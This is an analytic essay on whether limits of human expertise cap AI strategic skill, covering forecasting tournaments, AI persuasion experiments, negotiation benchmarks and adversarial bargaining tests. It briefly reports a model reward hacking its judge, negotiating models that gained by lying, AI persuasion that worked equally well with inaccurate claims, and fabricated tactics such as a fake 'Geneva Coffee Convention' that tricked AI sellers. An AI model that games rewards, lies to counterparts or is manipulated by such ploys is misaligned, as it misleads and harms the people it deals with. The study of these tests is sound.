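Kahneman and Klein argue that people are not simply inept, since they usually find a cue when it is strong and feedback is quick. Formulas do better than people when cues are weak, because they can detect small regularities and apply them consistently, although their predictions are still often wrong. Formulas need a clear outcome, many similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. College admissions meet these requirements, unlike a new alliance between two nuclear powers.

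### What people learn from one another

A defender of the bound can accept all of this and reply that people have other ways to learn. A senior politician has dealt with people all her life and has received quick feedback on much of what she does with them. She finds out within days whether a colleague kept a promise, and within seconds whether a joke offended him. Long-range strategy may be a wicked environment, while persuading people and judging whom to trust are kinder ones. If power depends mostly on this daily work with people, forecasting scores understate her skill.

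She also learned from older politicians, who corrected mistakes they had once made themselves. Much of this knowledge may never be written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Careful interviews uncovered the signs they used. Some were absent from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An AI trained on that literature would have missed some of these signs and might have learned others the wrong way round.

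Institutions also pass on lessons from past mistakes. A foreign ministry may have a rule about who must approve a promise to an ally because of a disaster that nobody now working there remembers. Newcomers benefit from that lesson without repeating the mistake.

Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, makes a related argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI. He says that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system makes mistakes. In politics, for example, no party would let an AI lose several national elections in order to learn from them.

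People plausibly have the advantage that the reply describes, but the evidence for its size is mixed. Experience seems to have helped the Canadian analysts and the expert negotiators but not Tetlock's experts or the trial lawyers. However, the studies of the last two groups did not measure how well people build trust or hold a coalition together. Apprenticeship can also pass on errors, as it would have if the typhoid doctor had taught his method to students. And researchers turned the nurses' unwritten knowledge into a course for new nurses, which an AI could also read.

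### What AI can use instead

AI can draw on written records of far more careers than any person could live through. Forty strategists with twenty campaigns each would supply the 800 campaigns in the earlier example. But records of politics and business are a biased sample. Hogarth and colleagues point out that journalists looking for the causes of business success study successful companies, which leaves out failed ones that may have done the same things. Reading more such books would not correct the bias. Language models clearly absorb facts from these records, but it is still conjecture that they can learn better strategic judgment from them than the writers had.

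Past questions with known answers offer a more reliable signal. A developer can ask a model for the probability that a government will fall, hide everything written after the date of the question, and reward a low Brier score. If the true probability is $p$ and the model answers $q$, its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest when $q = p$, so over many questions the reward favours accurate probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* showed in 2025 that training on known answers works for mathematics and code, and Grove's review shows that formulas fitted to known outcomes work for noisy human behaviour. So this method has good support for forecasting. Its extension to strategy is conjecture, because the answer to "Did the government fall?" does not teach a model how to bring a government down or save one.

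Developers can also pay people to grade a model's work, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Training on experts' rubrics has improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, but long training on trained judge models led DeepSeek's model to reward hacking. Even honest graders can teach only what they believe. If experienced diplomats reward plans that sound tough, the model will learn to write such plans whether or not they work.

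Simulated opponents are the most speculative of these resources when applied to politics. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who experienced simulated outcomes, one after another, gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. But the simulations' designers knew the rules that produced the outcomes, as AlphaZero's developers knew the rules of chess.

Cotra and Narayanan leave open whether skills learned in games, code and simulations transfer to messier tasks. Cotra suggests they might, and she worries that AI companies could build very flexible systems almost entirely in this way before anyone outside notices. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer from games, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his speed limit, but neither he nor Cotra claims that this has happened.

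### Why a shared cause need not mean equal skill

The evidence on fund managers and from the clinical studies suggests that poor feedback handicaps people as well as machines. A defender of the bound therefore cannot conclude from missing feedback alone that human experts will stay ahead.

But the same shortage of feedback can affect two learners very differently. Kahneman and Klein note that a child does not need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, was trained on millions of scored attempts. A strategist who learns something useful from twenty campaigns stays ahead of a machine that learns almost nothing from them, even though both lack feedback. The machine may overtake her, however, if it can learn from a reliable record of 800 campaigns that she will never have time to study.

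## Separating correctable error from chance

How far a machine could outperform a human strategist depends on why she fails. If her errors are correctable, a machine that avoids them will do better. If outcomes depend mostly on chance, a machine can easily match her results, but being more skilled will gain it little.

The Brier score makes the distinction exact. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a government has a probability $p$ of falling this year, and a forecaster says $q$. Her expected score is

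$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is irreducible error, which remains however skilled the expert is, and the second is correctable error. If $p$ is 20%, the best expected score is 0.16. An expert who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.09 is correctable.

Nobody can observe $p$, so we cannot tell from an average score how much of it is correctable error and how much is chance. Experts in two fields might both average 0.24 when the best possible score is 0.10 in one field and 0.23 in the other. A perfect machine would improve on the experts' score by 0.14 in the first field but by only 0.01 in the second.

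Irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster can find out. A newspaper reader may give an invasion a 30% chance when the general who has his orders is nearly certain of it. A machine with access to more documents could therefore exceed a limit that holds for people, even if it reasoned no better than they do.

Researchers can look for correctable error by checking whether anyone does better on the same questions. If someone does, some of the error was correctable, but if no one does, the remaining error is not necessarily chance. Green and Armstrong's role-playing novices predicted decisions that experts had missed, so some of the experts' error was correctable. A much larger test took place in the 2010s.

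### How much the Good Judgment Project improved forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. The volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers could change their forecasts until a question closed.

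The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in checking how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates and guarding against overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others joined online teams whose members shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them "superforecasters".

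The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 to 2, twice the range used so far, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
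| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Halfway through a question's forecasting period, training alone lowered error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%, compared with untrained people working alone. Superforecasters had about half the error of that baseline group. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these averages are not perfectly comparable, but superforecasters also did much better when Mellers and colleagues compared scores question by question.

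In a later tournament described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), about half an hour of training also improved accuracy, by 0.56 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 71% of untrained ones.

Picking the top 2% after one year could simply have picked the luckiest people. In a *Book Review* of *Superforecasting*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If luck is independent from year to year, then

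$$\text{correlation between years} = \frac{\text{Var(skill)}}{\text{Var(skill)} + \text{Var(luck)}}$$

so lasting differences between people explained about two thirds of the variation in their yearly scores. Someone who was two standard deviations better than average in the first year should then fall back to about 1.3 in the second. The superforecasters did not fall back in either of two successive years, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Working in elite teams probably made them better than they had been alone.

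Some of that lasting difference comes from diligence. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, written by a participant, says that the best performers followed the news and sometimes updated a forecast after the outcome was effectively settled, which improved their scores without requiring foresight. He doubts that superforecasters are special except in making an effort that most people don't. But late updating cannot explain why superforecasters were already far ahead in the first week.

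Whether the advantage came from insight or effort matters little for a comparison with AI. Neglecting a question is a correctable error, and perhaps the easiest one for a machine to avoid, since software can reconsider every question each hour.

The project also used an algorithm to combine individual forecasts. The algorithm gave more weight to better forecasters and to recent forecasts, then moved the result away from 50%. That last step makes sense if people hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds an independent clue that justifies 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, while a simple average would give 70%.

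Forecasters' skill still matters when their forecasts are combined. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a pooled score of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, a difference of about a quarter. Atanasov (2023) reports evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may affect its accuracy more than the method of combining their answers. According to Alexander, the project's final forecasts were 30% better than those of professional analysts with classified information. That figure compares two forecasting systems, so it doesn't mean that the average superforecaster beat the average analyst by 30%.

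### What happened to the gain over longer horizons

Superforecasters' proportional advantage was smaller for forecasts made further ahead. In a question's last week, their error was 73% lower than that of untrained people working alone, but in its first week it was 46% lower. The percentage was smaller in the first week because everyone made larger errors then, while the gap in points hardly changed (0.21 in the first week and 0.19 in the last). Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained group was in the last.

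This is evidence of a large correctable error over a few months. The longest question stayed open for 418 days, so the tournament did not measure skill over the five or ten years that a political strategy may take.

Some of the remaining error was surely chance. One question, posed in September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Because trained teams had sensibly moved closer to zero, they scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

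Mellers and colleagues write that nobody knows how much further forecasts could improve. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the project had no statistical models for most of its questions. The project therefore did not try everything that might have helped.

### Whether trained people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams and use simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They believe the main human handicap is speed, which is decisive in chess but irrelevant to most real tasks. In forecasting and persuasion, they argue, chance causes most of the remaining error, and people are already close to the limit it sets.

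The prediction concerns people like the superforecasters, who are rare. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* puts them at about 1.5% of 14,300 volunteers. The officials in Friedman's survey would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, an AI could do far better than the people who now advise many governments.

They are unsure how much allowance to make for "well-known but minor" human limitations, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. A small allowance would be reasonable, but a generous one could leave the prediction with little practical meaning. For example, an AI that is no more persuasive than a good canvasser in any one conversation, but holds a million patient conversations at once, would have much more influence.

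Good calibration wouldn't show that people are near the limit either, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster may still have poor discrimination. The superforecasters' advantage came largely from better discrimination, and nobody has shown that their discrimination had reached its maximum.

The restriction to persuasion against self-interest matters when judging experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss tests in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or could give a £20 bonus to charity. Success in such tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. But the restriction also leaves out much of politics. A party leader who offers a rival a ministry in exchange for support is not asking him to act against his interest, and a voter who changes parties may lose nothing. An AI could gain a great deal of influence by finding out what people want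 and offering it to them.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, replies to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that someone writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit, someone in 2010 individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 teams of superforecasters working without software. Human evolution, the group adds, did not select for the lowest possible Brier score, so it would be a coincidence if people had reached it.

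People have repeatedly placed the limit too low, but this history does not show how much room for improvement remains, since each gain could be smaller than the one before. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

Other critics point to the prediction of protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. A long plateau in human results therefore does not prove a natural limit. But a protein's shape follows from stable physical laws, and researchers can check predictions against laboratory measurements, so the example does not show how far political forecasts could improve.

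The AI Futures Project argued that if people were near a true limit, the best of them would cluster just below it. In the discussion under the reply, one reader answered that they do seem to cluster, because Aristotle, Euler and Einstein look roughly comparable even though the world's population grew enormously between their lifetimes. Another reader noted that the birth canal limits the size of human heads, so a cluster might reflect a limit on human bodies rather than on what a mind could do.

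Ordinary variation could explain the pattern even if there is no limit. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 50 million people will be about 5.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 billion about 6.3, so a population 160 times as large adds less than one standard deviation at the top. In forecasting, superforecasters did much better than trained teams, which suggests that most trained people had not reached a limit, although the superforecasters may have been closer to one.

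AI has since competed directly with strong forecasters and persuaders, and those tests are better evidence about the prediction than analogies with geniuses. An AI that matched the best forecasters would still make many mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that "superforecaster-level" refers to the combined accuracy of skilled people, not perfect foresight.

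### Whether long horizons make intelligence less useful

Barak and Edelman argue that information processing helps less as the time horizon grows. They compare long-range strategy with weather forecasting. Sophisticated models are much better than simple rules at predicting the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for later dates, and eventually even the best model does no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many unpredictable people affect one another.

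A simple model of a chaotic system shows why more ability buys so little. Suppose that a small error in measuring today's conditions doubles every $d$ days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown from $\delta$ to $\Delta$. The useful horizon is then

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

If errors double every three days and a forecast can tolerate an error 32 times the initial one, it is useful for 15 days. Halving the initial error adds only three days, and even a thousandfold improvement adds only about thirty. (These numbers are invented, and Barak and Edelman do not claim that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.)

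The argument is strong against elaborate plans that fix every move years in advance, but weaker against strategists who revise their plans as events unfold. A machine that assesses each week's situation slightly better than its rivals could build up a large advantage over ten years without predicting the tenth year.

A long horizon does not by itself reduce the value of intelligence either. A reader of the essay mentions the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. That plan took years and required exceptional ability, but mathematics does not change while people work on it. Unpredictability makes intelligence less useful, and it often increases with the horizon in politics, but not necessarily everywhere.

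Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from other researchers, who had matched Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests with the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | About 1.2 |
| Economists | About 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | About 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | About 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | About 0.7 |
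| Mayors | About 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | About 0.4 |

The heads of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors but scored lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on these tests, about three standard deviations above average. They acknowledge that firms might do better with cleverer executives, but find this implausible because firms already pay executives so much.

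The scores are good evidence that boards look for other qualities too. They say much less about how useful intelligence is. Suppose boards could identify the one man in a thousand who is most suitable to run a large firm. On a bell curve, those men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If suitability has a correlation of $r$ with the test score, their average score would be

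$$3.4 \times r$$

A correlation of 0.25 gives the observed 0.85. Intelligence could therefore be one of many useful qualities, and boards could be choosing perfectly even if no executive is a genius. Doctors score higher at least partly because medical schools admit students on academic results, which resemble the army's tests more than an executive's record does.

High pay doesn't guarantee that boards choose well either, since they may mistake an executive's luck for skill.

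All of these men also fall within the human range, so we cannot tell from their scores what would happen if a chief executive could read every contract and customer complaint in the company. That ability might add little profit, or it might allow a way of running the firm that no human executive could attempt. Another reader of the essay objects that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so it is not enough to show that intelligence usually has little effect on strategy. That is true, but someone who fears such a strategy should at least be able to suggest where an AI might find one.

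### Whether political talent has a low ceiling

A skill ceiling is the level beyond which more ability barely improves results. It is low in noughts and crosses, where any careful adult can avoid losing, and very high in chess. Some sceptics of superhuman persuasion argue that politics is closer to noughts and crosses, because social life is noisy and people adapt to attempts to influence them. They expect high ceilings mainly in fields with clear rules, little noise and an objective measure of success.

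Their evidence is that no politician has repeatedly risen to power in different political systems. On this view, famous leaders were the right people at the right time. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. In sales, beyond a fairly low level of skill, success depends mainly on finding suitable customers and making many attempts.

The lack of repeated success is weak evidence, because a political career offers few chances to repeat it. We cannot test, for example, whether Churchill would also have risen in Brazil if he had moved there at thirty. The point about sales may be right, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because a machine with little skill can still make many attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 200 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

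Critics of the argument cite Robert Caro's biography of President Lyndon Johnson as evidence of extraordinary political talent. Johnson became the Democrats' leader in the Senate during his first term and was famous for knowing what each colleague wanted. His record there is better evidence of skill than a single election victory, because he had to win many votes among people who knew his methods. But he first reached the Senate by winning his party's primary by 87 votes, amid strong evidence of fraud, and he became president because Kennedy was assassinated. His career suggests that skill can matter a great deal inside a small institution, but that chance largely determines who gets to use it there.

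The limit on persuasion may also differ between addressing a crowd and talking to one person. A speech to millions has to use the same words for everyone, so a few facts about public opinion may be enough to write a nearly optimal one. A private conversation can draw on everything the speaker knows about the listener. Human politicians cannot spend fifteen minutes alone with every voter, so nobody has observed how much such conversations could achieve on a national scale. Listeners might learn to distrust these conversations, as people learned to distrust unsolicited sales calls.

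Some critics of low ceilings also argue that general intelligence predicts success in almost every field, even among the most able people. Others reply that the correlation is modest and varies by field. The Swedish scores are compatible with both views, because intelligence can improve results in politics without being their main cause.

### How much skill decides a contest

The formula below separates the size of an advantage from its effect. If two sides have skills $a$ and $b$, the first side wins with probability

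$$p = \frac{a^m}{a^m + b^m}$$

where $m$ measures how much skill decides the contest. When $m$ is zero, each side wins half the time whatever its skill. When $m$ is large, the better side almost always wins.

| Advantage in skill | $m = 0.3$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 times | 67% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 times | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Doubling a player's skill helps little when $m$ is 0.3, but a hundredfold advantage still wins four contests in five. Low $m$ therefore means that returns to skill diminish, but the win rate has no ceiling below 100%. There is such a ceiling if luck alone decides a fixed share of the contests. If that share is half, even a perfect player wins only 75% of the time, because they win every contest that depends on skill and half of the rest.

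Small advantages also add up over many contests. A side that wins 55% of the time will win a majority of 101 independent contests about 85% of the time. The accuracy of a single forecast in the Good Judgment Project depended largely on luck, but a whole season of forecasts revealed lasting differences between people. A war or a national election produces one result and is seldom repeated soon, so a small advantage is less likely to show in the outcome.

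Chess resembles the right-hand column. Picking shares resembles the left, or something even lower, because market prices protect even novices. Lawsuits probably also belong towards the left, since much depends on the law and the facts of the case. Kiser and colleagues found that a case's circumstances predicted errors better than the lawyers' personal characteristics did. A national election between two established parties may be similar, because both sides hire professionals and neither campaign controls the economy. Building a majority among a hundred senators is probably further to the right, at least for someone who knows them as well as Johnson did.

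Wars and coups are harder to classify because strength can come from things other than skill. If $a$ and $b$ include soldiers and money, the stronger side may win most of the time, even though a better general would change few of the results. An AI with excellent judgment but no troops would then start with a small $a$. Its skill would help it in a coup only if it could first persuade, pay or deceive people who command soldiers.

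These placements are guesses, since no one has measured $m$ for most political contests. We also can't infer it from past results between well-matched professionals. If one side is only 5% more skilled and $m$ is 3, that side wins about 54% of the time. If it is twice as skilled and $m$ is 0.3, it wins about 55%. These win rates are almost the same, but a newcomer with ten times its opponent's skill would win almost every contest if $m$ is 3 and two out of three if $m$ is 0.3.

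## Testing AI against the same experts

A comparison between AI and experts is fair only if both have the same information and the same amount of time. The experts should be professionals rather than people recruited online for an hourly fee, and they need a real incentive to win. Otherwise the AI may win only because its opponents were not good at the task or were not trying.

Voters, customers and rival negotiators should also know when they face an AI, because that knowledge changes how people behave. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory game, played for money, in which everyone picks a number and the closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds, a player who expects an average of 50 should pick 33. If the others reason the same way, she should pick 22, and repeating this reasoning leads perfectly rational players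 to pick zero. People picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero.

The tests also need more than one round, because a weakness that nobody notices in the first game may decide all the later ones. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat a Go program that was stronger than the best professionals, using a tactic researchers had found by searching for the program's weaknesses.

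Equal time is the hardest of these conditions to interpret. An AI in real use will write faster than a person, so a test without a time limit shows who would win in practice. Adding a time limit helps to explain the result. No study of AI so far meets all of these conditions.

### Persuading voters and donors

The most thorough test is of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human persuader or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader's effect is how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

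The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best four earned prizes of up to £1,000, and every debater earned a bonus based on how well they did relative to the AI. Another group came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants that Hackenburg and colleagues held to find the persuasive equivalent of superforecasters. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

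| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

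The coaching was an attempt to let the experts adapt. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. (The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

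Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI reply more slowly and briefly. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions every day until its average message length was close to the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

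The likely reason is that the AI normally fits more claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI had no significant advantage after a statistical model controlled for that number. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

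The AI reached expert parity when it wrote as little as the debaters, and beat them when it wrote more. The tie may understate its skill with short messages, because it was still instructed to rely on information, which suits long ones. But its lead at full speed falls short of outright superiority, which would require beating capable people who have tools of their own. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaign could give its canvassers ready-made paragraphs or an AI.

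The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they were promoting a familiar cause. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, listeners gave 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but canvassers usually work face to face and may be less effective when typing.

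Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people against their self-interest, and neither result is a strong test of that. Listeners lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Donors gave up at most a pound, which they had only just received, for a cause many people already admire.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation long before an election would therefore achieve little, but the effect of weekly conversations is unknown.

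The study's comparison is fair in that the human persuaders were professionals who had prepared and had something at stake. It is less fair in its treatment of the listeners, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine and had no reason to resist. Nobody argued the other side. A voter in a real campaign hears from both parties, and if both use AI, much of the advantage may cancel out.

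Persuasion of this kind is also easier to verify than most politics, because researchers can measure the listener's opinion within minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used such measurements to train AI. From 56,283 conversations, they built a model that predicted how far each possible reply would move a listener. Another AI then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but it helped the most advanced models much less. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Developers can therefore get feedback on what people say they believe straight after a conversation, but that feedback does not yet cover whether a party wins power.

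### Predicting events

AI can probably now forecast as well as experts, at least on questions that get a clear answer within months. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, found that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI with superforecasters on a changing set of questions, found that the two were about level. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

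This is weaker evidence that AI is better than the best people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks the main advantage of AI is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. AI has also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. Strategists need answers to these questions most, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on them. The results so far therefore don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, but any version of the bound that keeps AI below the experts is wrong for ordinary political forecasts.

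### Bargaining for a share

A negotiator, unlike most forecasters, faces an opponent who responds. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students bargain with GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The students were finishing a negotiation course at a leading American business school. As in earlier laboratory exercises, private instructions told each side what every deal was worth to it, and what it would get by walking away. If $v$ is the value of the deal to one side and $b$ is the value of walking away, that side's share of the gains is

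$$\frac{v_1 - b_1}{(v_1 - b_1) + (v_2 - b_2)}$$

In the first exercise, the only issue was the price of a property. Across 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains on average and the students took the rest. If the seller could get $500,000 elsewhere and the buyer would pay up to $600,000, an even split would put the price at $550,000. With GPT-5 as the buyer, its average share would put the price at about $540,000.

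The difference is too large to be chance, but skill may not explain all of it. GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers, so any advantage the buyer had in this exercise would look like skill on GPT-5's part. Reversing the roles in half of the negotiations would have shown how much of the difference came from the roles.

Zhu and colleagues did assign roles at random in a second exercise, which covered several terms of a job offer. The students had just received extra teaching on how to trade one term against another. The students took 53.8% of the gains and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 40 negotiations. The result rules out a large advantage for GPT-5 here, but a small advantage for either side would be hard to detect in so few negotiations.

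A third exercise measured joint gains, meaning how much of the available value two negotiators found together. Pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the maximum, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%. People often leave value unclaimed because they assume the other side wants the opposite of what they want, and GPT-5 was less prone to this kind of mistake. Other models did worse than the students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80.0%, but this rose to 90.3% when extra software made them track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round.

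Two copies of one model may cooperate well because they reason alike, so the 96% does not show how much value GPT-5 would create with a person. The students were not professionals, although Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. The students' incentives were course credit, feedback and a lottery. They did each exercise only once, with at most six rounds of messages, so they had little time to discover a weakness and no rematch in which to use it.

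A single meeting also rewards behaviour that would backfire in a long relationship. When Zhu and colleagues set different models against each other, those that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares, as did those with worse reputations.

Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four language models under the same conditions, some of which gave one side much more power. The people adjusted to their position and their opponent, while the models opened with extreme offers and aimed for the same kind of outcome whatever their bargaining power. More capable models did not negotiate better. That last finding conflicts with the wide differences between models in *PieArena*, so it may apply only to the models tested.

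Negotiators with similar total gains can also behave differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models made about the same overall gains in a trading game. According to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A negotiator who always asks for little does well among similar negotiators, but an opponent who notices the habit can wait for a better offer.

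Experiments between AI systems help explain these mixed results, although they can't show how AI would do against people. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some models what the other side wanted. The models understood this early and accurately, but often used it to please the other side without asking for anything valuable in return. That is almost the reverse of the usual human mistake of misjudging what the other side wants. The final deal also depended heavily on the opening offers.

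Training may correct that failure, because a computer can score the result of a bargain with fixed values. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a medium-sized model that learned from such scores. The model's gains were more than twice those of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and it held up against AI opponents instructed to be hostile. Bargaining over price is therefore adversarial but largely verifiable, so the bound gives little reason to expect AI to stay weak at it. A peace settlement has no comparable score, so developers cannot use the same method to train AI to negotiate one.

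### Opponents who look for a weakness

An average share is weak evidence of how an AI fares against an opponent who deliberately searches for a way to cheat it. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues tested this at Microsoft with a small market in coffee beans. The AI seller valued each bean at $4 and the AI buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. Without special instructions, two copies of GPT-5 agreed on such a price in all 1,000 trials.

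The researchers then used about 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate some 30,000 strange tactics for the buyer. One buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2. Another said a mathematical problem in its payment software kept it from offering more than $3. GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of these negotiations, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did so in 17.1%.

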